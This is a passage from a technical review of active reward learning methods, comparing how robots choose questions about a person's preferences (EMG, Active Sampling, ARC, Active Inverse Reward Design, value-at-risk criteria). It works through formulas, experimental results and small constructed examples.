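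The difference also appears when time is not limited. In a shorter report on the same domain, Cohn and colleagues let the robot ask up to seven questions. EMG, choosing each question from 16 random candidates, led to a lower loss than Active Sampling choosing from 1,024.

A hybrid method combines the two. Active Sampling ranks 16 random questions, and EMG scores them in that order until time runs out. The robot then asks the question with the highest EMG so far. For a single timed question, the hybrid matched or beat either method alone at every time limit. Entropy quickly filters out questions whose answers the robot can already predict, and EMG then estimates which of the remaining questions should raise value most.

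Cohn and colleagues then tested sequences of questions, with about two seconds of computation for each.

| Method | Questions scored each time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EMG | 2 random ones | worse than Active Sampling |
| Active Sampling | 400 random ones | worse than the hybrid |
| Hybrid | 16 by entropy, then the top 2 by EMG | best of the three |

The hybrid took only about 4 per cent longer than EMG alone. EMG with four candidates took twice as long and did better than all three, except on the first two questions, where the hybrid was ahead. Both EMG and the hybrid kept improving with more candidates, but Active Sampling did not.

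The better method therefore depends on whether computation or the person's time is scarcer. If questions are easy to answer and the robot has little time to compute, Active Sampling may be the better choice. If each question interrupts a busy operator, a few more seconds of computation are probably worth it. These experiments used only simulated people, so they do not measure how much interruptions disrupt an operator's work.

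Cohn's thesis offers some theoretical support for using entropy as a filter. Let H be the highest entropy of the best action in any state, N the number of candidate rewards, and Vmax and Vmin the highest and lowest possible values. The expected loss is then at most

(1 − e⁻ᴴ) N (Vmax − Vmin).

If H is zero, the robot knows the best action everywhere and loses nothing. But the loss can never exceed Vmax − Vmin, and with 2,500 candidates the bound is lower than this only when the robot is more than 99.99 per cent sure of the best action in every state. The evidence for the filter therefore comes mostly from the driving experiment.

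The thesis also proposes a different way to save computation. The robot first finds the question it would ask if it could ask anything, such as which of two whole plans the person prefers. It then picks the permitted question whose answer would leave it least uncertain about the answer to that ideal question. This second step needs no further planning. When Cohn tested the method on recommending houses, it found questions of nearly the highest value as long as the permitted questions were varied enough and included some good ones.

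### Looking only one question ahead

To score sequences of questions properly, the robot would have to consider every question it might ask after every answer. In the 441-state puddle world, looking two questions ahead with a plain search would take about 3.1 million planning runs, and looking three ahead would take 5.5 billion. Cohn and colleagues therefore checked how much the robot loses by not looking ahead.

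In their 2010 paper, Cohn and colleagues tested EMG in two tiny worlds, a tree with seven states and a grid with nine, and with two kinds of question, about rewards and about transition probabilities. In each of the four combinations, the robot used EMG to choose two questions, one after the other. They compared the result with the best fixed pair of questions, which they identified with hindsight. EMG did better in two cases and slightly worse in the other two. It could compete because its second question can depend on the answer to the first.

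Myopia can also make a question look too valuable, so a robot that expects to learn more anyway may give up too much for an answer. In the tree, EMG's estimate of the gain from the best question about transition probabilities was 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 when the robot later received one random piece of information for free, and 0.0121 when it received two.

The robot may also ask too early. In the grid, the average gain from a question about transition probabilities rose from 0.715 to 0.869 when the robot waited to ask until the answer would affect its next action. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards.

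In all these tests, the operator gave the exact reward or probabilities, so one answer fully resolved the robot's question. An unreliable person's answer to an action query resolves much less, and EMG can then assign no value to a question that is worth asking.

Suppose that action 1 is better than action 2 by 1 with probability 0.9 and worse by 1 with probability 0.1, that beta is 1, and that this choice is the robot's only decision. The learned policy picks action 1 and has an expected loss of 0.1. If the person picks action 2, the probability that action 1 is better falls from 0.9 to 0.77, and the robot still prefers action 1. If the person picks action 1, the robot becomes more confident in that action. Neither answer changes the policy, so the EMG is zero.

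A second contrary answer in a row would lower the probability to 0.55, and a third would lower it to 0.31, at which point the robot would switch. Three contrary answers in a row have a probability of about 0.057. The first question has no value by itself, but if the robot could commit to asking three times, its expected gain would be about 0.022, roughly a fifth of the loss it now faces.

If the robot stops when EMG reaches zero, it will never ask a question here and will keep its one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The same happens if it asks only when the gain exceeds the cost of a question, however small that cost is. An EMG of zero means that no single answer would improve the policy, but the policy may still be wrong, and more questions may still be worth asking.

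This problem would arise more often with people who make more mistakes. One contrary answer overturns odds of nine to one only if beta times the difference between the actions exceeds about 2.2. In the driving tests beta was 40, so a difference of 0.055 was enough, and the problem may rarely have arisen.

Chajewska and colleagues avoid the problem with stopping because their program stops when the expected loss falls below a threshold. In the example the expected loss is 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.05 the robot would keep asking questions. It would still need a way to choose the next one, since every question that cannot change the policy by itself has an EMG of zero. Policy entropy could break the tie, because it is 0.47 bits in this state and zero in any state where the best action is the same under all the candidate rewards.

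## 2018: asking what tells most about the reward

In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) criticized earlier methods for asking people to name the best action in a single state shown out of context, which people are not used to doing. They also argued that policy entropy and expected value measure only indirectly what the robot learns about the reward. Their algorithm, ARC, shows the person a whole trajectory to critique, choosing the one whose labels should change the posterior over rewards most.

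The complaint about indirect measurement matters only if the robot needs the reward itself. EMG is designed to ignore information about the reward that would not improve the policy. Cui and Niekum want the reward partly because it carries over to new environments better than a policy does.

### Critiques instead of actions

An action query assumes that the person knows what the robot can do and can name the best option. That is reasonable on a grid with four moves, but a robot arm moves continuously. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) consider it impractical to ask someone for the motor commands that suit one arm position. Cui and Niekum also describe a robot that hits an error after deployment and contacts a remote call centre, with nobody present to give a demonstration.

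Cakmak and Thomaz had people teach a humanoid robot that asked whether it had performed a skill correctly, requested new demonstrations, and asked whether some feature of the task mattered. People found it easiest to say whether a performance was correct, but they thought the questions about features were the smartest. In a separate experiment, 12 people learned tasks from recorded demonstrations and asked their own questions. About 82 per cent of these questions concerned features, and 14 per cent asked whether an action or a performance was right.

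If the person rejects a whole trajectory, the robot cannot tell which part was wrong. ARC therefore lets the person cut the trajectory into segments. If the robot heads for the goal for five steps and then turns away for three, the person marks one point and labels the two segments, which gives the robot eight labels, one for each action.

### What a label means

Cui and Niekum assume that the person calls an action good if it is optimal and bad if it is not, with occasional mistakes. For any candidate reward, they set the probability of "good" to the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert would pick the action, and the probability of "bad" to one minus that. Good labels therefore affect the posterior exactly as demonstrations do. Bad labels add a new kind of evidence, since a demonstration never directly shows what the person rejects.

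Calling one action bad is the same as choosing the other when there are only two, but it rules out just one action when there are four. Suppose the four are equally likely to be best and the person never errs. Naming the best action then gives the robot 2 bits, while labeling one action good or bad gives it 0.81 bits on average. A good-or-bad label can never give more than 1 bit on average.

This model does not fit states with several optimal actions. If two actions tie and the others are much worse, the model gives each tied action a probability of 0.5 of being called good, although a careful person would call both good every time. After the person labels one of them good, the robot favours rewards that make that action uniquely best. Labelling the other action good corrects this.

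### How much a label should tell

To measure how far a label moves the posterior, ARC uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(R) log [P(R) / Q(R)],

which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ.

In the earlier example, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and beta at 1, an answer of "good" for action 1 raises the first reward's probability to 0.988, a divergence of 0.65 bits. An answer of "bad" lowers it to 0.027, a divergence of 1.13 bits.

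The robot does not know which label it will get. Cui and Niekum point out that an action the robot believes to be good with probability 0.99 would shift the posterior a long way if the person called it bad, but that this will hardly ever happen. They therefore weight each divergence by the current probability of the label:

G = P(good) D(new posterior if good ‖ old) + P(bad) D(new posterior if bad ‖ old).

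In the example the weights are 0.596 and 0.404, so the score is 0.84 bits.

This score is the mutual information between the label and the reward. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the derivation step by step. Write y for the label. The weighted sum of divergences is

Σ P(y) P(R | y) log [P(R | y) / P(R)],

summed over labels and rewards. Since P(y) P(R | y) is the joint probability P(R, y), this equals

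Σ P(R, y) log [P(R, y) / (P(R) P(y))],

which is the definition of mutual information. The last expression treats the reward and the label alike, so the robot can compute it from either side. It can ask how much the label reduces its uncertainty about the reward, or how much knowing the reward would reduce its uncertainty about the label:

G = H(y) − Σ P(R) H(y | R),

where H is entropy. In the example, the label has an entropy of 0.973 bits. If the robot knew the reward, 0.130 bits would remain because the person sometimes errs. The difference is again 0.84.

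If the person never errs, the reward determines the label, so the score is the entropy of the answer. With two actions and no ties, this equals the policy entropy computed from optimal policies, so in this case Lopes and colleagues were already measuring information about the reward. The two scores differ when the person sometimes errs, when there are more than two actions, or when actions tie.

### Estimating it from samples

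ARC computes the score from distributions over the reward. For each candidate action, it runs one Markov chain to sample the posterior that would follow a good label and another to sample the posterior that would follow a bad one. It then has to estimate the divergence between two distributions from samples alone.

The estimator comes from Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*. Where samples are dense, the nearest ones are close. For each of n samples from the new posterior, the robot measures the distance ρ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new samples and the distance ν to its k-th nearest neighbour among m old ones. If ν is much larger than ρ, the new posterior has put probability where the old one had little. With d reward parameters, the estimate is

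(d/n) Σ log(ν/ρ) + log(m/(n − 1)).

Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú proved that the bias vanishes as the number of independent samples grows. But ARC's samples come from a Markov chain, so each depends on the one before. Cui and Niekum keep only every twentieth sample to weaken this dependence. As printed, their sampler also records a reward only when it accepts a move, whereas a standard sampler records the current reward again after a rejection. Leaving out these repeats gives the most probable rewards too little weight.

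The factor d magnifies small errors. With 48 parameters, a ratio of distances that is consistently 1 per cent too large adds 0.48 natural units (nats) to the estimate. A good-or-bad label can provide at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so the error is more than two thirds of that maximum.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) had shown how to avoid both the estimator and the extra chains by computing the score from the entropy of the answer instead of the entropy of the reward. Each sampled reward gives a probability of "good", and the score is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies. ARC assumes that the labels in a trajectory are independent once the reward is known, so even for an eight-step trajectory the robot could calculate the probabilities of all 256 label combinations from the samples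 it already has.

Cui and Niekum say ARC's main practical problem is computation. Brown and colleagues later measured 866 seconds per question on an 8 by 8 grid, compared with 0.01 seconds for their own criterion. Much of this time comes from how ARC computes the information gain, and the other formula would avoid it.

The equations and the pseudocode also weight the labels differently. The equations correctly average the probability of each label over the robot's current belief. The pseudocode averages it over the belief the robot would hold after hearing that label. If each updated belief sums to one, the resulting scores can be badly wrong. Suppose the person never errs, one question is equally likely to get either label, and a second will get "good" with probability 0.99. The correct scores are 1 bit and 0.08 bits. The pseudocode gives every label a weight of 1, because the robot is certain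 of a label once it has heard it. The scores become 2 and 6.7 bits, so the robot asks the second question, even though its answer is almost certain in advance.

The pseudocode has a milder version of this problem, because it scales the beliefs to sum to one only after adding up the weights. If the person never errs and the list of candidate rewards is fixed, the weights are in the right proportion. However, ARC draws new samples for every question, so the scale can change from one question to the next. Cui and Niekum do not say whether the code behind their results follows the equations or the pseudocode.

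Even the correct score has a known weakness. ARC's equations use the divergence of the new belief from the old one, which Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2014) warn about in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*. They recommend the divergence of the old belief from the new one instead. Cui and Niekum cite this paper when defending their divergence partly by its asymmetry, which they say helps to avoid local optima.

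They warn that maximising the expected fall in entropy can go wrong when a learner's first observations mislead it. In their example, two observations had given the wrong one of two models a probability of about 90 per cent, and the learner asked its next question right beside its existing points. Evidence for the correct model would at first have made it less certain, which the criterion counts as a loss. Their own version counts any change of belief as progress, and it chose a more useful point. It has a drawback for a robot that trusts its teacher almost completely, as ARC does in most of its experiments. The divergence has no upper limit in the direction they use, so a question that could nearly rule out a single improbable reward may get a very large score.

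### From single actions to trajectories

ARC samples rewards from the posterior, computes the optimal policy for each, and uses the trajectories these policies produce as candidates. Every trajectory the person sees is therefore optimal for some plausible reward, though that reward may not be the person's own. Scoring every possible trajectory would be impractical, because four actions allow about 65,000 sequences of eight. Building a trajectory greedily, one action at a time, would be faster, but the robot might then step back and forth between two squares, which a person would find hard to judge.

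ARC scores each candidate as follows:

1. Estimate the information gain of the first action's label.
2. Add that action to the data with the label the robot currently expects.
3. Estimate the gain of the next action given this enlarged data set, and continue to the end.
4. Add up the gains, multiplying by a further 0.9 for each step.

Step 2 prevents the robot from counting the same information twice. If the first label would settle whether blue squares are bad, later steps across blue squares add little. The discount gives later actions less weight because their estimates depend on more assumed labels. If the first action has a weight of 1, the eighth has 0.48.

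The sum would equal the mutual information between the reward and all eight labels if it had no discount and were averaged over every label the earlier actions might receive. ARC uses only one assumed sequence of labels, so Cui and Niekum expect its estimates to be poor at first and to improve as the robot learns.

### The experiments

The main tests used random 8 by 8 gridworlds. Each cell had a random set of features, and its reward was the sum of the random weights of those features. Cui and Niekum varied the number of features from 8 to 48 and ran 100 experiments for each number. A simulated person labelled each action according to the optimal policy for the true reward. The robot assumed a beta of 200, which treats the person as almost infallible.

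The experiments compared ARC with random trajectories and with Active Sampling. In each iteration, ARC and the random method showed one trajectory of up to eight steps, while Active Sampling asked for the best action in the eight states with the highest policy entropy.

After four iterations, ARC's average policy loss was about midway between the other two. After twelve, ARC had almost caught up with Active Sampling, and on the grids with few features it was slightly ahead. Cui and Niekum had predicted that Active Sampling would start out ahead, because the best action usually gives the robot more information than a good-or-bad label does.

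The methods ranked differently when compared by effort instead of iterations. A segmentation point, a label and a demonstrated action each counted as one unit of effort, and repeating an earlier answer counted as a tenth of a unit. Eight-step trajectories needed about two segmentation points on average. A critique would thus take between two and five units, depending on how the segment labels are counted, while demonstrating eight new actions takes eight. On grids with 48 features, ARC had the lowest loss per unit of effort.

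That result depends on how one kind of answer is weighed against another, and the count leaves out the time it takes to watch a trajectory and find the exact step where it goes wrong. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot choose between kinds of question by dividing information gain by a function of cost. It sets the cost at 20 for a full demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison of two trajectories and 5 for a good-or-bad verdict. When all costs were equal, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then for comparisons, but with these costs it asked for many more verdicts. The costs were chosen as an example and the teacher was simulated, so neither paper shows how much effort the answers take a real person.

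The comparison also put Active Sampling at a disadvantage, because it had to pick eight states at once, and some of them may have covered the same uncertainty. ARC accounted for such overlap within a trajectory.

A more basic problem is that ARC differs from Active Sampling in both the kind of question and the criterion for choosing it. Cui and Niekum did not compare information gain with policy entropy on action queries, or use policy entropy to choose trajectories for critique. When the person almost never makes mistakes, the two criteria measure almost the same thing for a choice between two actions, so ARC's advantage per unit of effort may come mostly from the critiques. The comparison did not include EMG.

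In the second task, a simulated robot had to place an object relative to two others on a table. It could move its hand in eight directions or keep it still, and 32 features described each position. Cui and Niekum tested four true rewards, with 100 runs for each. ARC's first query was random, and its second and third concentrated on the areas with high reward. After five iterations, ARC had a lower policy loss and a lower entropy over rewards than either alternative.

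They attribute this partly to the task's small size and partly to ties between actions. Under one of the four rewards, several actions were equally good in some states. The simulated person named only one of these actions when asked, so Active Sampling could not learn about the others. As a result, its entropy over rewards rose after the seventh iteration. ARC could show the other actions and have them labelled good.

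The last tests added noise to between 10 and 40 per cent of the answers on grids with 16 features. At 40 per cent, ARC did better when the robot assumed a lower beta. Real people may err more systematically, for instance by marking a segment one step late whenever a mistake becomes obvious only afterwards. Cui and Niekum planned a study with real users but had not run one.

### Reward entropy and policy loss in one small grid

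Cui and Niekum report figures for one run on a 5 by 5 grid where each cell had one of five features. The robot started with two demonstrations and then asked about one action at a time.

| Iteration | Expected information gain | Entropy over rewards | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.26 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 4.96 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 5.29 | 150.42 | 0% |

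Entropy and policy loss both fall throughout, as they observe, but a large drop in one can come with a small drop in the other. Between the first and second iterations, entropy dropped by 71.70, 88 per cent of its total recorded decline, while policy loss dropped by four percentage points. Between the third and fourth, entropy dropped by only 1.28, or less than 1 per cent, while policy loss went from 24 per cent to zero.

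Cui and Niekum do not define policy loss, but every figure in the column is a multiple of 4 per cent, and the grid has 25 cells. The column therefore probably shows the share of cells where the robot would choose a wrong action, which fell from 15 cells to 8, 7, 6 and then none. If so, it does not show how much value the wrong actions lost, and the last six could have lost very little or a great deal.

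The expected gains cannot be mutual information in bits or nats, because one good-or-bad label can give at most 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Errors in the nearest-neighbour estimate or the weights in the pseudocode could have inflated them. The absolute level of the entropy also means little. *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) notes that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how one represents the parameters, while mutual information does not. Cui and Niekum state neither the unit nor the method of calculation, so it is safest to read the entropy column as a rough index of how spread out the sampled rewards were.

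Even so, the mismatch is expected, because many different rewards lead to the same policy. One label can rule out many of these rewards without changing the policy, while another can shift the mean reward slightly, but enough to correct the action in several cells.

One run is enough to show that a fall in reward entropy does not measure how much the policy improves at each step. It cannot show how closely the two are related on average, and in the object-placing task the method with the lowest entropy also had the lowest loss. The run also does not show that another criterion would have reached zero loss sooner, since the fourth label may have worked only because of what the robot had learned from the first three.

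Choosing questions by information gain about the reward can select a poor question when the aim is a good policy. Bajgar and colleagues' example contains a state where the robot does not know which of two actions is better. With beta at 2, asking there gives 0.085 bits about the reward. If we add a state where action 1 is better by either 0.1 or 1.5, with equal probability, the person would pick action 1 there with probability 0.55 or 0.95 respectively, so asking gives 0.175 bits. The robot therefore asks in the added state, where no answer can change what it does. Information gain does select the right question in the original example, because when action 1 is better by 4 or 6, the person almost always picks it and the answer reveals almost nothing. Bajgar and colleagues later tested the same criterion under the name Reward-EIG.

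Some of the information may not concern behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) observes that distances between reward parameters correlate poorly with functional differences, for instance when two rewards differ only by potential shaping.

### Asking about reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the same criterion for a different kind of question. The method is for a designer who tries a reward function, watches how the system behaves in a training environment, and adjusts the function until the behaviour looks right. The final reward function may still be wrong about anything that made no difference in training.

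In the paper's example, a program buys plane tickets for Alice. She wants cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars more to avoid a stop and 3 dollars more to avoid flying overnight. She writes a reward function that penalizes price and stops, but forgets to penalize overnight flights. The program still picks the right flight from the training set, but the next time it buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper.

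The active version offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which would lead to the best choice in the training environment. One leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other to an 8-dollar daytime flight. She would buy neither, because a 7-dollar flight suits her better, but her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. Demonstrations of good behaviour would only show the 7-dollar flight again.

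They follow Houlsby and colleagues in scoring a question by the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the robot knew the true reward. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from noise in the answer. For example, if two reward functions lead to equally good behaviour whatever Alice wants, she chooses between them at random. The entropy of her answer is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if the robot knew her true reward, so the score is zero. A robot that used only the first term might keep asking such questions. Houlsby and colleagues describe classifiers that do this by repeatedly requesting labels for the most ambiguous cases.

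The subtraction also matters for less extreme questions. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 leaves the answer about as hard to predict (its entropy rises from 0.973 bits to 0.999), but the information it carries falls from 0.84 bits to 0.03.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight shopping and on a 10 by 10 grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. They also simulated the designer, with a known beta of 0.5. After each of 20 questions, they measured the regret of the policy for the mean reward in 100 environments the robot had not seen. Questions chosen by information gain led to much lower regret than random ones. The robot computed the behaviour for each available reward function beforehand, so it did not have to plan while choosing among these questions.

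Information about the reward predicts performance better in these tests than in Cui and Niekum's, where the robot acted in the same grid it had learned in. A difference between rewards that never affects behaviour in one environment may well affect it in one of a hundred others, as it did when Alice bought her second ticket.

Low reward entropy can still be misleading when the robot's assumptions are wrong. In one experiment, the true reward depended on both features and products of features. A robot that assumed a simple weighted sum of features ruled out nearly all its candidates and became quite certain of the reward, but its regret in new environments stayed high because the true reward had never been a candidate. A robot that allowed for the products did much better, even though it asked only about simple weighted sums.

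## 2018: the claim that none of the three considers the risk of the learned policy

Later in 2018, Cui and Niekum joined Daniel Brown in criticising all three criteria, including their own. Brown and colleagues claim that the existing methods "do not consider the risk of the actual policy learned by the robot" and "do not explicitly use the performance of the robot's learned policy" to choose questions.

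The second claim is stronger. A method could use the policy's average performance and still ignore its risk, so the first claim might hold for a method where the second fails.

### Estimating a loss the robot cannot observe

Brown and colleagues say the gap exists mainly because, until shortly before their paper, nobody had a practical way to estimate a robot's policy loss from demonstrations. They mention two earlier guarantees, by Abbeel and Ng (2004) and by Syed and Schapire (2008), but consider both too loose to use.

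The older guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being on the road or touching another car. A policy's value is then the weighted sum of how often each feature is expected to occur under that policy. If the robot encounters every feature about as often as the person does, its policy is worth almost as much as the person's, whatever the weights are. But a few demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the person's frequencies, and the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of weights.

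Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a bound on policy loss that focuses on the rewards the demonstrations make likely. They imagine a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and should know how far its policy might fall short before anyone uses it. The robot calculates its policy's loss under each sampled reward, sorts the losses and takes a high quantile, moving slightly higher to allow for sampling error. For example, with 100 independent samples, the 99th smallest loss is an upper bound on the 95 per cent quantile, with 95 per cent confidence.

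They tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 gridworlds. After one demonstration, Syed and Schapire's guarantee put the loss below 142.59 on average, while the new bound put it below 0.94. After nine demonstrations the figures were 47.53 and 0.13. The older guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what the new bound achieved with one. The true loss stayed below the new bound in 98 per cent of trials.

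The new bound is tighter partly because its guarantee is weaker, since it ignores the least likely rewards and relies on the model of the person. In a further test, the simulated person took a random action 20 per cent of the time. When the robot assumed a beta of 50, which treats the person as far more reliable than that, the true loss often exceeded the bound. Beta values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds.

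This history explains why no active method had used a high-confidence limit on the policy's loss, but it doesn't mean that none had used the policy's performance at all. Cohn and colleagues had been averaging the value of policies over a posterior since 2011. A robot that can compute its loss under each candidate reward can sort those losses as easily as average them.

### Four measures of risk

Suppose the robot has sampled 100 rewards. Its policy loses nothing under 90 of them, 10 under six, and 100 under the remaining four. "Risk" could refer to any of these numbers:

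| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | the mean over all the samples | 4.6 |
| Value at risk (VaR), level 0.95 | the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 95 per cent of the time | 10 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), level 0.95 | the mean over the worst 5 per cent | 82 |
| Worst case | the largest loss under any reward still considered possible | 100 |

If the four largest losses were 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss would rise to 40.6, the CVaR to 802 and the worst case to 1,000. The VaR would stay at 10, because it depends on where the worst 5 per cent of losses begin, not on how large they are.

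Brown and Niekum define the VaR of a loss Z at level α as

inf{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}.

They chose value at risk because it is well known and easy to estimate from samples, and they name CVaR as a possible replacement. The confidence level, commonly 0.9 or higher, reflects how much the user fears a disaster. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used the same measure to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

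Their driving experiment shows why they did not use the worst case. The robot saw one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. It then had to rank three policies by how much each could lose. One avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, one stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
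|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound rated the safe policy as the most dangerous because it puts all the weight on the feature whose frequency differs most from the demonstration, which here was the choice of lane. A person who cared only about lanes would have been very unlikely to drive as the demonstrator did. The VaR bound takes this into account and ranks the policies correctly.

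All four measures concern uncertainty about the reward, which differs from the randomness of events. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) illustrates the difference with a company that mails catalogues. Even if the company's model is perfect, how much a single customer buys depends on chance. An error in the model affects the average over all customers, so mailing more people does not cancel it out.

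Policy loss involves only the second kind of uncertainty, because a policy's value already averages over chance events. If the robot knows the reward and accepts a 1 per cent chance of breaking a vase because this is optimal on average, its policy loss is zero by every measure in the table. But a robot that wrongly believes the person does not care about vases makes the same mistake every day.

A low value also differs from a large loss. In Mannor's account of percentile optimisation, the planner applies a VaR criterion to value, looking for the policy that guarantees the highest value with a chosen probability. Under some rewards every policy may do badly, so value can be low even when the robot could not have done better. Loss is more useful for choosing questions, because an answer can only help where a better policy exists.

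### Testing the claim on each criterion

Suppose two robots have the same posterior, but one would execute a good policy and the other a random one. Active Sampling has both ask the same question, because its score does not depend on the robot's own policy. Information gain about the reward also depends only on the posterior and the model of the person. Both of the 2018 claims therefore hold for these two criteria.

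EMG is different because it subtracts the value of the learned policy from the value of the policy the robot would adopt after an answer. The 2018 paper describes EMG as maximising the expected gain in policy value. When the paper calls existing methods purely exploratory, it cites Lopes et al. and Cui and Niekum, but not Cohn et al.

The stronger claim, that earlier methods do not use the performance of the learned policy, is wrong about EMG. In EMG's formula, the performance of the policy the robot would learn from each answer determines which question it chooses. The one possible defence of the claim is that the present policy's value cannot change the ranking of the questions, as Cohn's thesis showed, but this applies only to the other term in the formula.

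The claim about risk holds if risk means the tail of the loss distribution, but not if it means expected loss, which EMG already accounts for. EMG averages over the posterior, so a rare large loss counts only in proportion to its probability. If the person answers reliably, a 6 per cent chance of losing 100 adds as much to the score as a 30 per cent chance of losing 20, although the two differ in both VaR and worst case.

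### Four states and four different questions

A small constructed example shows how much the criteria can differ. The robot will start in one of four states, A to D, choose between two actions, and stop. The rewards in the four states are independent, and beta is 1. For each state, the first table gives the two possible advantages of action 1 over action 2, their probabilities, and the chance of starting there.

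| State | Advantage of action 1 | Chance of starting there |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 (0.5) or −0.1 (0.5) | 0.40 |
| B | +4 (0.6) or −4 (0.4) | 0.45 |
| C | +10 (0.94) or −100 (0.06) | 0.05 |
| D | +5 (0.55) or −5 (0.45) | 0.10 |

Action 1 is optimal for both the mean reward and the most probable reward in B, C and D. The two actions tie in A, so we can let the robot pick action 1 there too.

State C can serve to show each calculation:

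- **Policy entropy.** Action 1 is best with probability 0.94, so the entropy is −0.94 log₂ 0.94 − 0.06 log₂ 0.06 = 0.327 bits.
- **Reward information gain.** The person's answer has an entropy of 0.3276 bits. Knowing the reward would leave 0.0007 bits, because the person almost never errs when so much is at stake. The difference is 0.327 bits.
- **EMG.** With probability 0.06 the person picks action 2, and the robot avoids a loss of 100 by switching. Weighted by the chance of starting in C, this gives 0.05 × 0.06 × 100 = 0.300.
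- **Value at risk.** The loss is zero with probability 0.94, which is short of 0.95. The smallest amount that covers 95 per cent of the probability is therefore 100.

The same calculations for all four states give these scores, with the highest in each column in bold:

| State | Policy entropy (bits) | Reward information (bits) | EMG | 0.95-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.000** | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
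| B | 0.971 | 0.843 | **0.688** | 4 |
| C | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.300 | **100** |
| D | 0.993 | **0.935** | 0.222 | 5 |

Each criterion selects a different state. Policy entropy is highest in A, where the odds are even, although the robot can lose only 0.1 there. Reward information is highest in D, because the odds are nearly even and the person's answer is reliable. EMG is highest in B, where the possible loss is substantial and the chance of starting is high. VaR is highest in C. Only EMG uses the starting probabilities, but multiplying the VaRs by them would still leave C highest.

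The next table shows what each question leaves at risk. Both measures use the loss averaged over the four possible starts.

| Question | Criterion that selects it | Expected loss afterwards | 0.95-VaR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.265 | 5.04 |
| A | Policy entropy | 1.264 | 5.00 |
| B | EMG | 0.577 | 5.00 |
| C | VaR | 0.965 | 2.34 |
| D | Reward information | 1.043 | 5.00 |

Asking in B reduces the expected loss most, by more than half, but leaves the 6 per cent chance of a disaster in C. Asking in C reduces the tail risk most, because it almost eliminates that chance, but it leaves a 40 per cent chance of losing 4 in B, where the robot starts almost half the time. Asking in A barely improves either measure.

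The choice of C under VaR is also sensitive to small changes in probability. If the probability of the disaster were 4 per cent instead of 6, the loss in C would be zero with probability 0.96, so its 0.95-VaR would drop from 100 to 0. The robot would then ask in D and ignore the possible loss of 100 in C. CVaR would only fall from 100 to 80, so it would still rank C first. A small error in estimating the posterior can change the VaR choice in the same way when a probability lies near the cutoff.

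### Present loss and expected improvement

Policy entropy and VaR measure current uncertainty and potential loss, respectively, whereas reward information gain and EMG predict how much an answer would improve the robot's knowledge of the reward or its policy.

In state A, the policy entropy is 1 bit before the question and 0.998 bits afterwards, whatever the person says, because someone with a beta of 1 is almost indifferent to a difference of 0.1. In this example, knowing the reward in a state means knowing the best action there, so the expected fall in entropy, 0.002 bits, equals the reward information gain. A robot that chooses its question by the expected fall in policy entropy, rather than its current level, asks about D instead of A.

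The same switch does not change how the four states rank by expected loss. Weighted by the starting probabilities, they now contribute 0.02, 0.72, 0.30 and 0.225, which is the same order as under EMG. EMG and VaR therefore disagree in this example only because EMG averages the losses and VaR measures their tail.

Measuring the present level of risk requires less computation and can avoid a weakness of EMG. In the earlier example where the robot had a one-in-ten chance of losing 1, EMG was zero because no single answer could change the policy. The 0.95-VaR is 1, so the robot would still have a reason to ask.

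But a large present loss does not guarantee that an answer will help. ActiveVaR, the criterion Brown and colleagues propose, counts everything the policy would lose from a state onwards, including through later mistakes. For example, a corridor might have only one available action, which leads to one of two junctions with equal probability. At each junction there is an independent 4 per cent chance that the robot's planned choice would lose 100, so the 0.95-VaR there is zero. In the corridor, the chance that at least one of the two choices is wrong is 7.8 per cent, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the VaR is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45.

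A robot that asked where VaR was highest would ask in the corridor, where the person has only one possible answer. It would learn nothing and would have the same reason to ask there again. With CVaR it would ask at a junction, where the score is 80, compared with about 46 in the corridor. A criterion based on expected improvement would score the corridor at zero.

### Choosing questions by the worst-case loss

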